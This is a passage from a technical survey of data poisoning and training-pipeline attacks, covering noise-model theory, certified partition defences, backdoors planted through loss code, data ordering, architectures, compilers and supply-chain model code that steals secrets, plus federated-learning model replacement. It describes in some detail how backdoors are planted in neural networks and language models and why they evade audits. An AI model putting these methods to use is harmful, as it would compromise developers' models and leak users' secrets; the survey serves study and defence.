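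The result is very different if the inputs come from one fixed distribution that the learner may rely on. For any number $r$, however large, there is a family of functions that an efficient learner can learn under malicious noise at some rate $\eta$, but that no efficient learner can learn even to 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate $\eta/r$. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

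The construction hides a secret key in each function. On some inputs, the labels give the bits of a long codeword, each repeated many times, and a learner can work out the key from the codeword. On the other inputs, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. To predict those labels, a learner has to recover the codeword.

An injection attacker who wants to hide a bit of the codeword can only add examples that give it the opposite value. The learner then sees both values, knows that the bit has been tampered with, and treats it as missing. Even when many bits are missing, the code lets the learner narrow the possibilities to a short list and test each candidate on the pseudorandom labels. A modification attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 without leaving a contradiction. Every codeword consists mostly of 0s, so the attacker needs to change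 only a few bits to make the learner see all 0s, whatever the key was, and the gap between the two attacks grows as 1s become rarer.

So injection is weaker because the original evidence stays in the data, where it contradicts the attacker's. A learner that ignores contradictory examples loses this advantage. Blanc, Huang and colleagues define such a learner as one whose output doesn't change when somebody adds the same input twice, once with each label. An injection attacker can therefore replace a clean example with two additions, one that cancels it by repeating its input with the opposite label and one that supplies the new example. If a learner of this kind tolerates malicious noise at a rate of 10%, it can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 5%. The factor of two can't be improved, again assuming one-way functions exist.

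This factor of two depends on the learner ignoring contradictory examples, which neural networks don't do. With the usual loss functions, a contradictory pair pulls the network's prediction for that input towards even odds. The one-feature classifier doesn't meet the definition either, since adding the value 10 once to each class moves its boundary from 5 to 5.05.

The other two theorems don't transfer either. The equivalence theorem requires a learner with a proven guarantee for every distribution, which deep networks don't have. The unlimited gap applies to neural networks, as it does to every efficient learner, but only on a family of functions designed to produce it. Blanc, Huang and colleagues call that family artificial and leave open whether any natural family behaves the same way.

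Shen's results on halfspaces, which classify inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on, suggest a modest gap. For a broad class of input distributions that includes the bell curve, the same efficient algorithm tolerates a noise rate proportional to the target error under both malicious and nasty noise. However, the nasty case is easier for the learner than the standard definition, because the learner may request its data in several batches and the attacker has to corrupt each batch before the next one arrives.

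### Estimating a mean

Statisticians have compared injection and modification on a simpler task, estimating the centre of a set of points. An attacker can move the ordinary average any distance by adding or substituting a single extreme point, but the median is much harder to move.

Suppose the clean data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If an attacker adds very large values until they make up 10% of the data, the median moves to the point with 55.6% of the clean data below it, which is 0.14 above the true centre. If the attacker instead replaces 10% of the data, all from below the centre, with very large values, the median moves to the point that had 60% of the clean data below it, which is 0.25 above the centre. Modification therefore moves the median 1.8 times as far as injection, and the ratio again approaches two as the attacker's share of the data falls.

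Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, show that even in Huber's model, every estimator's error in this example is at least proportional to $\eta$, however much data the learner collects. The median achieves error proportional to $\eta$ even under strong contamination, so the best achievable errors in the two models differ only by a constant factor.

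With many dimensions, computing time matters again. Until 2016, every known method either took time exponential in the number of dimensions or had an error that grew with it. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, describes the efficient methods that solved this problem. They rest on the fact that bad points can't move the average far without also stretching the data in some direction, so the learner can look for directions with too much variance and discard points there. Under strong contamination, their error is proportional to

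$$\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$$

The square root is about 2 when $\eta$ is 1% and about 3 when it is 0.01%. Kamath cites evidence that no efficient method can avoid this factor, and Canonne and colleagues note that efficient learners can do better against an attacker who only adds points. Modification's advantage over injection is therefore somewhat larger against an efficient learner than against one with unlimited time, but it grows very slowly as $\eta$ shrinks.

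This all depends on knowing that the data follow a bell curve. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example of another distribution where removing points does much more damage than adding them. A share $\eta$ of the data exactly equals the mean, and no other value occurs twice. With clean data, a learner can find the mean by waiting for a repeated value. An attacker who can modify data can move all the repeated points elsewhere, which leaves no information about the mean. An attacker who can only add points would have to create a second repeated value as a decoy, and one of the two would still be the mean.

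Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, found the same factor of two in a different problem, where the learner has to decide which of two known distributions produced the data. A learner that has enough data to withstand additions at rate $2\eta$ also has enough, up to a constant factor, to withstand general changes at rate $\eta$. They also found that an attacker who can only remove data is almost as strong as one who can only add it. Doubling the rate can still matter, because for some pairs of distributions even a tiny increase in the contamination rate greatly increases the amount of data the learner needs.

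### Certificates by partition

The theorems so far describe what the best learner could do. A certificate is a guarantee about one prediction of a particular model. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a way to get such certificates for ordinary neural networks:

1. Split the training set into $k$ parts. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part by looking only at the example itself, for instance by adding up its pixel values.
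2. Train a separate network on each part.
3. Let the $k$ networks vote on each new input, and output the class with the most votes.

An example that the attacker adds or removes affects one part, and so at most one vote, however cleverly the attacker designed it.

Suppose that 1,000 networks vote 600 to 300 for "dog" over "cat", with the other 100 votes spread over other classes. The worst thing that the attacker can do with one vote is to move it from "dog" to "cat", which shrinks the lead by two. After 149 such moves, "dog" still leads by 451 to 449. Another one produces a tie, which goes to the class that comes first in the developer's numbering. The prediction therefore withstands at least 149 additions or removals. In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the certificate is

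$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Replacing an example removes it from one part and may add the new version to another, because the new version has different pixel values. Each replacement can therefore change two votes, so 149 additions or removals correspond to only 74 replacements.

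Label flips are an exception. If the attacker can't change the images, the developer can assign them to parts without using the labels, so each flip affects only one part. Because the images are trustworthy, every network can also learn its features from all of them, using only the labels from its own part.

The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. The last column gives the number of changes at which the model still classifies half of the test images correctly with a certificate. The traffic signs come from a German dataset with 43 classes.

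| Dataset | What the attacker can do | Parts | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Certified changes (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 1,200 | 95.85 | 448 |
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 3,000 | 93.36 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 50 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 250 | 55.65 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 50 | 90.89 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 1,000 | 89.02 | 392 |
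| Traffic signs | Add or remove images | 50 | 89.20 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | Flip labels | 400 | 95.80 | 176 |

For CIFAR-10, a certificate against nine additions or removals covers four replacements in a training set of 50,000, and accuracy is about 25 percentage points lower than a normal network's. Certificates against label flips cover far more changes. Label flipping is a form of modification, so a limited power to modify can be much easier to defend against than an unlimited power to inject.

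A certificate is a lower bound, so an attack with ten images might well fail. It also assumes the attacker can use the whole budget on each test image separately, which is realistic for targeted poisoning but too pessimistic for indiscriminate poisoning. The label-flipping backdoor in the previous section used 1,000 flips, well above the 392 in the table.

These certificates cover backdoors, unlike the limits on average error. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee holds for inputs with a trigger as long as the trigger wouldn't have worked without poisoned training data.

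A certificate can never exceed $k/2$, so using more parts allows larger certificates but leaves each network with less data. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, each network gets about 50 images and is right only 23% of the time. To certify a language model against 250 added documents, a developer would need to train at least 500 models, each on a five-hundredth of the text, and run all of them to answer each question, which seems infeasible for a commercial chatbot.

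This trade-off may be unavoidable. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example in several networks according to a fixed pattern. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes $m$ clean examples to learn, no learner with $N$ examples can tolerate more than about $N/m$ poisoned ones. If this is right, both partition methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided their networks learn from as few examples as possible. The conjecture would also explain why the certificates are much smaller for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, whose digits are easier to learn.

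The certificates above assume that a single changed example is enough to change a network's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many label flips each network withstands, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the vote. With 10 parts, the old method could certify at most five flips. The new one certifies a median of 219 on CIFAR-10, compared with 173 for 1,000 networks of the same kind. They also certified a single network trained on all the data, and some of its predictions withstood 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

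The median of 219 is lower than the 392 that Levine and Feizi reached with a different kind of network, even though the newer measure is more lenient and leaves out images the model gets wrong. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and for real ones it is an approximation that improves with width. It covers only label flips, so it doesn't help a developer worried about injected images.

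*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to networks that learn from linked data, such as papers that cite one another. An attacker may flip labels or change links. With 100 parts, accuracy on one citation dataset fell to just over 20%, because each network was trained on so few labels. Accuracy recovered to between 70% and 80% when the networks labelled further examples for themselves and each other. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the data were too sparse to split into more than about ten parts, and hardly any predictions had a useful certificate against even one change.

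## Logic corruption: altering the learning algorithm

In the classifier with one feature, a single line of code computes the boundary by multiplying the sum of the two class means by 0.5. An attacker who changes 0.5 to 0.61 moves the boundary from 5 to 6.1, whereas an injection attacker needed 34 extra examples to push it just past 6. The attacker can also replace the formula with a fixed number to put the boundary anywhere. Neither edit changes any of the 200 training examples, so the contamination rate is zero and the error limits and certificates in the previous section give no protection.

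A boundary at 6.1 would misclassify the ten B examples at 6, and the developer might notice the drop in accuracy. A more careful attacker would leave the boundary at 5 and add a rule that any input with a 7 in its third decimal place belongs to class A. If the developer's own examples have at most two decimals, testing accuracy on them will not reveal the rule.

Chakraborty and colleagues write that it is very difficult to design a defense against an attacker who can alter the learning logic. In practice, an attacker may reach only one part of the training system, and some parts give much more power than others. Both Chakraborty and colleagues and Papernot and colleagues treat the capability as all or nothing.

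| Part | What the attacker changes | What stays clean |
|---|---|---|
| Loss computation | The code that measures the model's error | Stored data, architecture, and the code that updates the parameters |
| Order of examples | Which examples each training step uses | Stored data, labels, architecture, loss |
| Architecture | The layers and connections of $f$ | Data and training procedure |
| Randomness | The random numbers $r$ | Data, code, architecture |
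| Compiler | The translation of the finished model into machine code | Everything in the training formula, including $\theta$ |

Controlling the order of the training data or the randomness in training would not help someone attack the one-feature classifier, because a mean is the same in any order and training uses no random numbers. Neural networks are vulnerable to this kind of control because they learn in many small steps from randomly chosen examples.

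### The code that computes the loss

Much of the code in a typical training system comes from open-source projects and outside vendors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, consider an attacker who can change only the code that computes the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model.

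For each batch of training examples, the malicious code makes copies that carry the trigger and gives them the label the attacker wants. It computes the ordinary loss $\ell_m$ on the originals and a second loss $\ell_b$ on the copies, and returns a weighted sum:

$$\ell = \alpha_0\,\ell_m + \alpha_1\,\ell_b$$

The rest of the system then minimizes this sum as it would any other loss, so the model learns the developer's task and the attacker's together. The weights are hard to choose. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model's accuracy suffers. A blind attacker can't try several values and pick the best, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had the code compute the weights during training from the gradients of the two losses.

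A ResNet-18 network trained from scratch on ImageNet reached an accuracy of 65.3% with or without the attack. The attacked model labelled 99% of images with a nine-pixel trigger as "hen", compared with 0% for the normal model. When an existing model was fine-tuned instead, a one-pixel trigger was enough, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.9%.

The same method can plant more complicated behaviour. A model that counted the faces in a photo learned to recognise four particular people when one pixel was switched off, and was right 62% of the time. Another model, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, learned to call a review positive if it mentioned the director Ed Wood, and did so in 98% of cases. The last attack needs no access at test time, because other people will write the name in their reviews.

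The poisoned copies exist only in memory during training, so auditing the stored dataset won't reveal them. The code in effect performs data injection for the attacker, but it can do so in every batch, which makes it harder to counter than ordinary injection. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a defence that limits how far any one example can move the parameters and adds noise to each update. At settings strong enough to mitigate an attack that poisoned 1% of the dataset, the code attack still reached a 99% success rate without reducing the model's accuracy. The defence relies on poisoned examples being rare, but the code keeps making new ones throughout training.

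The attack leaves one trace, the additional time and memory needed to compute the extra loss. An attacker can reduce this overhead by altering only a tenth of the batches. Developers would notice the remaining overhead only if they knew how long training should take on their hardware with their settings, and often they don't.

### The order of the examples

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that changes only which examples the network sees and when, not the loss. The attack could run in the operating system, the disk, the storage service or the software that draws random samples. It need not alter any files, so every cryptographic hash would still match.

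Order matters because each training step uses a small batch to estimate the gradient of the whole training set. With a learning rate $\eta$ and $N$ batches, the parameters after one pass through the data are approximately

$$\theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\, \nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on batch $j$. The first sum is the same in any order. The second depends on which batches came earlier, because each of them had already moved the parameters when batch $j$ arrived. Random order keeps these effects from building up in one direction, and the attacker removes that protection.

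Optimising the second sum directly would take a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues have the attacker train a small substitute model on the batches as they pass by, then sort the examples by how badly the substitute predicts them. The attacker needs no access to the victim's model and no prior knowledge of the data.

Putting whole batches in a different order lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from about 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Moving individual examples between batches was far more damaging. The network's best accuracy was then between 26% and 31%, which it reached in the first pass, while the attacker was still collecting examples and hadn't yet changed anything. In nearly all later passes it did little better than guessing. The effect on a text classifier was less predictable, with one ordering lowering its accuracy by 34 percentage points and another by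 less than two.

An attack during a single pass can also have lasting effects. In one experiment, the attacker reordered batches only in the tenth pass, and accuracy was still three percentage points lower at the hundredth.

Planting a backdoor requires more than reordering the training data. The attacker looks for clean images whose combined gradient resembles the one that images with the trigger would produce, and feeds the network batches made mostly of those clean images. Some images therefore appear more often than they should, which is close to injecting extra copies. In the best setting, the trained model assigned 91% of triggered images to the attacker's class when the attacker could see the model, and 68% when they couldn't. Conventional poisoning with altered images achieved more than 99%. Results varied greatly with the trigger. With a pattern of white lines, the figures were at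 best 34% and 18%, compared with about 10% for an unattacked model.

An attacker who controls only the order of the training data can easily ruin a model, but will find it harder to plant a reliable backdoor. A ruined model is also the damage a developer is most likely to notice.

### The architecture

Developers often copy a network's definition from a public project and train it themselves. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) shows that the copied definition can carry a backdoor, even if the developer discards the supplied parameters and trains on entirely different data.

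The altered network has an extra connection from the input image to a layer near the end. Fixed operations on this connection detect black and white pixels close together, as in a small checkerboard. The connection adds roughly zero when there is no checkerboard, and the network learns normally, but when there is one it adds values so large that they outweigh everything else. The connection must have no trainable parameters and rarely activate by accident, since training would otherwise teach the network to compensate for it.

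Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared this architectural backdoor with one planted through poisoned data and one planted by editing the trained parameters by hand. All three worked when the victim used the attacker's model directly. The researchers then fine-tuned backdoored models for German traffic signs on Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data, the one from poisoned data faded slowly, and the architectural one remained. In the hardest test, they reset all the parameters and trained the network on photos of 12 celebrities. Only the architectural backdoor survived. With the checkerboard in the corner, accuracy fell to chance, and in the examples shown, the network identified everyone as Will Smith.

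The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) concludes that cleaning the data, resetting the parameters or fine-tuning is not enough on its own to remove such backdoors. It also describes later attacks that do more than cause wrong answers. Providers often process several users' requests in one batch, and a doctored architecture can leak or manipulate one user's results for another's benefit.

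The attacker gives up some control in exchange for persistence. In the original version of the attack, they can cause a wrong answer but can't choose which one, because they don't know what parameters the developer will end up with. Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain that choosing the answer would require a network whose connections treat the output classes differently. This asymmetry might look odd in a hand-designed network, but less so in the irregular networks that automated design methods produce.

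### The compiler

A compiler translates a finished model into instructions for a particular processor. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a backdoor that the compiler inserts during this step. The data, training code, architecture and parameters are all clean, so a developer who checked them would not find the backdoor.

The backdoor worked on every triggered input in both the image and the language tests, without lowering accuracy. It is this reliable because the compiler can insert an explicit check for the trigger, whereas a poisoned network has to learn one. The same paper lists an average success rate of 45% for ordering attacks, ranging from 16% to 91%.

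The researchers examined a compiled copy of BERT, a language model, to see whether anyone could find the backdoor. The program's overall structure looked unchanged, but the compiler had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. *ImpNet* calls detection from the compiled model "intractable in general", though possible for someone who already knows exactly how the attack works.

Here the attacker changes how the computer carries out $f_\theta$, which none of the three classes covers. This isn't quite logic corruption by the sorting test, since nothing to the right of the arrow in the training formula changes, and the attacker doesn't overwrite $\theta$ either.

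### Undetectable backdoors

The compiler attack is hard to detect in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that detecting a backdoor can be infeasible even in principle, at least for some kinds of model. In their setting, an outside firm trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input very slightly.

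"Undetectable" has the meaning it has in cryptography. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde{h}$ the backdoored one, and let $T$ be any test that runs in a reasonable time and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[T(h) = 1]\big|$$

is negligible for every such $T$, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. The tester may know exactly how the attack works and lack only the key.

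The paper gives two main constructions, which differ in what the tester can see. The first works for any classifier and protects the attacker from a tester who can only send queries. The firm adds a component that looks for a digital signature hidden in details of the input too small to matter, such as the last digits of pixel values. When the signature is valid, the component changes the output. Anyone who found an input on which $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ give different outputs would have forged a signature, so if the signature scheme is secure, testers will almost certainly find no such input, however many queries they have time to send. Bober-Irizar and colleagues count this construction among the few earlier attacks on architecture. A tester who can read the network might well notice the signature checker.

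In the second construction, the tester can see everything, including the parameters and the training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, in which the developer draws a large set of random features and trains only a simple final layer on them. A dishonest firm changes only $r$, drawing the features from a distribution that looks like a bell curve but has a secret direction built into it, and then runs the normal training algorithm on the customer's own data. Detecting the difference would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers.

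A classifier that resists small changes to its inputs can be indistinguishable from one for which every input has an adversarial example that the firm knows how to find. In that case, no efficient test of the finished model could certify that it is robust.

The theorem doesn't show that backdoors in ordinary deep networks, trained in the usual way, are undetectable to someone who can read the parameters. It also doesn't cover cases where the customer watches the training or supplies the random numbers. Even an undetectable backdoor may still be removable.

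Backdoors in ordinary networks are also hard to detect and remove, but for different reasons. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models. Looking for statistical anomalies in the parameters was fast, but much less effective on large models than on small ones. Searching for the trigger was arguably more successful but required a lot of computation, and it is infeasible for large language models because they accept too many possible inputs. Models also learn misleading shortcuts, which can behave like backdoors, so a detector may find one that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance.

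### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) addresses how to remove backdoors. Its defense never runs the model on the input that the user wants an answer for.

Suppose the true relationship is linear, say $f(x) = 3x$, and a supplied model follows it almost everywhere but gives a wrong answer at $x = 4$. To find $f(4)$, the user picks a random number, say 2.7, and queries the model at 6.7 and 2.7. The model returns 20.1 and 8.1, whose difference, 12, is the correct answer. The attacker chose 4 in advance but can't predict the random number, so the two queries are unlikely to hit a backdoored input. Repeating this with other random numbers and combining the results makes an error even less likely.

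The method works even against undetectable backdoors, and the user needs no access to the model's code or parameters. But the task must have a rule for recovering the answer for one input from the model's answers about random others. The paper proves results for relationships that are close to linear or polynomial and for functions dominated by a few simple waves. Nobody knows a comparable rule for the content of photos, so the result doesn't yet help with image classifiers or language models.

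### Model code that steals secrets

The attacks described so far cause wrong answers, but logic corruption can also compromise privacy. Companies often download an open language model and fine-tune it on internal documents using their own offline computers, assuming this keeps the documents from leaking. But many models come with code from the model's author that runs when someone loads the model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests what a malicious author could do with this code.

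The attacker's code makes the model memorise passwords, access keys and similar secrets in the training documents. When the company later offers the model as an online service, the attacker retrieves the secrets by asking for them in a particular way. The attacker only ever has access to the public service, not to the company's systems.

Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in three datasets, where they made up about 0.37% of the text, the same density as sensitive material in a collection of real business emails. The attacker recovered between 98.4% and 100% of the secrets character for character. An earlier method that poisons the downloaded parameters, without control of the code, recovered none. The model's scores on its intended task were at most 2.9% lower than after clean fine-tuning, and training took 13.8% longer.

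The attack becomes less reliable when there are many secrets to remember. With 0.68% of the text, the share of secrets recovered fell to 67% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 85% for one with 8 billion. Training with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example, stopped the attack completely. But it also removed more than half of the improvement expected from fine-tuning, and malicious code running inside the training process could switch it off.

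The precondition, running someone else's code, is common. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run the model author's code. They also cite a count of more than 45,000 repositories across five platforms that ship such code without isolating it from the rest of the user's system.

### What attackers have done so far

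Researchers developed all these attacks. In public incidents, both outsiders and insiders have gained access to the code that machine learning developers run, but they have mostly used that access for purposes other than altering the learning algorithm.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The company said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected, and called online claims of losses in the tens of millions of dollars exaggerated. Reuters reported the following month that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about 1.1 million dollars, accusing him of manipulating code. If the accusation is right, this is a real case of logic corruption. The interference appears to have disrupted training, and ByteDance didn't allege a backdoor.

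PyTorch is a widely used library for building and training neural networks. In late December 2022, an attacker published a malicious package on Python's public package index under the name of a component that PyTorch's experimental daily versions needed. For about five days, installing one of those versions on Linux could fetch the malicious package, which sent files and access keys from the user's computer to the attacker. According to PyTorch's maintainers, the stable version was not affected. As far as anyone has reported, the attacker altered no models.

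Attackers also compromised Ultralytics, a package developers use to train and run object-detection models. In December 2024, they exploited the project's automated build process to publish several versions that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Again, there is no report of altered models.

Both packages ran on machines where people train models, so the attackers could have tried something like the attack on the loss. Mining cryptocurrency makes money immediately, while a backdoor is useful only if a particular victim deploys the model and the attacker can reach it. A miner also gets noticed because it slows down the computer, whereas a successful backdoor might go unnoticed, so these cases can't show how often anyone has planted one. They do weaken the objection that attackers never have this kind of access.

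### How difficult defence is

The warning from Chakraborty and colleagues is about right for a customer who receives only a finished model. It is too strong for a developer who runs the training, because an attacker must get a corrupted component past the developer before training starts, and the developer can examine each component.

Reading code without other aids seems to be an unreliable way to find backdoors. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a small test in which 14 reviewers compared clean and backdoored implementations of two models. Before they were told about backdoors, most reviewers preferred the backdoored version of each model. After they were warned that there might be a backdoor, one reviewer found it in one of the models, and nobody found it in the other. Several reviewers also marked harmless components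 as suspicious.

Automated review did no better against the code that steals secrets. Li and colleagues ran four standard security scanners, which raised no alerts. They also asked two AI models to audit the code, 30 times in total, but neither identified the attack, and both described the code as unusual engineering. They concede that someone who carefully traced how data flows through the code might find the attack.

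Checks designed for one kind of attack look more promising. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that their malicious loss requires extra passes through the network, which change the graph of operations that the training software records. An expert could check and sign this graph once, and the software could then compare every training step with it. At the time, the tests in three of the most popular code libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. The graph check assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code. Against malicious architectures, Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any network with a direct path from its input to its output. Some legitimate designs also use shortcuts between layers, so a strict rule would probably need exceptions.

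Reading source code doesn't help when the program that runs differs from the source. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, so two parties can build it independently and compare the results. This should expose malware that enters during the build, as in the Ultralytics case. It should also expose a doctored compiler, provided the second party has a clean one.

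A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. Developers who required a signature from PyTorch's maintainers would have rejected the impostor package. Signatures don't help if the publisher is the attacker, like the malicious model author in Li and colleagues' study, or if the attacker compromises the signing process.

A customer who hires an outside firm to train a model needs evidence of what ran on the firm's computers. Some processors can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program they loaded, which lets the customer check that the firm ran the agreed training code. The attestation doesn't show that this code is harmless, and it covers only what happens inside the protected processor. If a disk outside the processor determines the order of the training examples, an ordering attack can take place while the attestation remains valid.

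The customer could also repeat the training and compare the results. For the one-feature classifier this takes a moment, and any difference in the boundary proves that something is wrong. Neural networks trained on graphics processors can differ slightly between runs even with the same random numbers, so a small difference is only weak evidence of a problem. Repeating the training also takes as much computation as the first run.

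With a proof of training, the customer doesn't have to repeat the training. The firm supplies a cryptographic proof that $\theta$ is the output of $\text{train}(f, X, y, r)$, and the customer can verify it quickly. Producing the proof is slow, however. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step, with 16 images, for a network of 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a single pass through the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 would take about a month, and the largest language models have many thousands of times as many parameters.

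A valid proof that the firm ran the agreed training does not show that it chose its random numbers fairly. In the second construction by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, the firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and the backdoor is entirely in the numbers it claims to have drawn at random. Shumailov and colleagues draw the same lesson from the ordering attack and ask developers to show where the randomness in their training comes from. The customer therefore has to supply the random numbers, or generate them jointly with the firm in a way that neither side can control.

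## Control of model updates and of supplied weights

An attacker who can write a model's parameters doesn't need to corrupt the data or the training code. In the classifier with one feature, such an attacker replaces the 5 with a 9. Whoever supplies a finished model has full control over its parameters. A participant in federated learning has less control, because a server combines that participant's parameters with everyone else's.

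### How federated learning combines updates

Companies use federated learning when the training data are private. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, give the examples of Google's Gboard, a phone keyboard that predicts the next word, and WeBank, which predicts credit risk. In each round, the server sends the current model $G$ to $m$ of the $n$ participants. Participant $i$ trains it further on local data, ends up with a model $L_i$, and sends back the difference. The server then computes a new model:

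$$G' = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G)$$

Here $\eta$ sets how much the model changes in one round. When $\eta = n/m$, the new model is the plain average of the local models. The data never leave the participants' devices, so the server can't check which data, if any, produced an update.

### Scaling an update

A participant who wants the new model to be $X$ can solve this formula for their own submission. Late in training, the honest participants' changes roughly cancel out, which leaves

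$$L_{\text{attack}} \approx G + \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G)$$

In the attack that *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls model replacement, the attacker scales up a model update by exactly the factor by which averaging will shrink it.

Suppose 100 participants train the one-feature classifier together. In every round, all of them submit a boundary and the server averages the submissions. The honest participants' data all give a boundary of 5. One attacker wants the average to be 9 and submits $5 + 100 \times 4 = 405$.

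| What the attacker can submit | Submission | New boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 405 | 9 |
| The result of training on false local data | 10 | 5.05 |
| Any number, but the server limits each change to 1 | 6 | 5.01 |

The attacker in the second row can't reach 405 because no set of values between 0 and 10 gives a boundary above 10. With data alone, an attacker would have to control 80 of the 100 participants to move the average to 9. The limit in the third row is stricter. The boundary stays at about 5.01 even if the attacker repeats the attack, because the honest participants submit 5 again in every round.

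Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 image classification, with 100 participants, ten of them taking part in each round, and on a next-word predictor trained on the posts of about 83,000 Reddit users. In the image task, the attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or racing stripes, as birds. In the text task, the attacker wanted the model to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name. Immediately after a single round with one malicious participant, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time, and accuracy on the ordinary task didn't suffer. An attacker who only poisoned local data failed to plant a backdoor in a single round.

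Over many rounds on CIFAR-10, attackers who controlled 1% of participants and scaled their updates did as well as data poisoners who controlled 20%. For next-word prediction with scaling, 0.01% of participants was enough to make the backdoor work half the time. The paper puts the share data poisoners needed for this at 2.5% in one place and 0.5% (400 of 80,000) in another, so scaling reduced the number of attackers needed by a factor of either 250 or 50.

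Scaling was less useful in other experiments. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying the malicious parameters by 5 or 10 made the backdoor only slightly more successful, lowered the model's accuracy, and risked making the update stand out. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that the honest changes did not cancel out during training, contrary to the derivation's assumption. Its attacker therefore used a factor between 1 and the number of participants, and needed a larger one when the participants' data were more alike.

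The backdoor also fades as honest participants go on training, at a rate that depends on whether their data change the parameters that carry it. In the next-word predictor, 94% of the parameters describe individual words, and participants update only those for words in their own posts. A backdoor tied to a rare sentence can therefore last a long time. Vassilev and colleagues note that most such backdoors fade unless the attacker keeps taking part, but that those planted in the least used parameters last longer.

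### Rules that limit one participant's influence

The server can replace the plain average with a rule that tolerates some false submissions. Norm bounding shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size, like the limit of 1 in the example. The median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum uses only the local model that is closest to its neighbours.

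The median stays at exactly 5 despite the submission of 405, but only because all the honest participants agree. Suppose 80 honest participants have boundaries spread evenly between 4 and 6, and 20 attackers submit values just above 6. The median moves to 5.25. A trimmed mean that drops the top 20 and bottom 20 values also gives 5.25, because it removes the 20 lowest honest values along with the attackers. The plain average would move less, to about 5.2. Both the median and the trimmed mean limit the effect of extreme submissions, but when honest participants disagree, attackers can still shift the result by submitting values close to the honest range.

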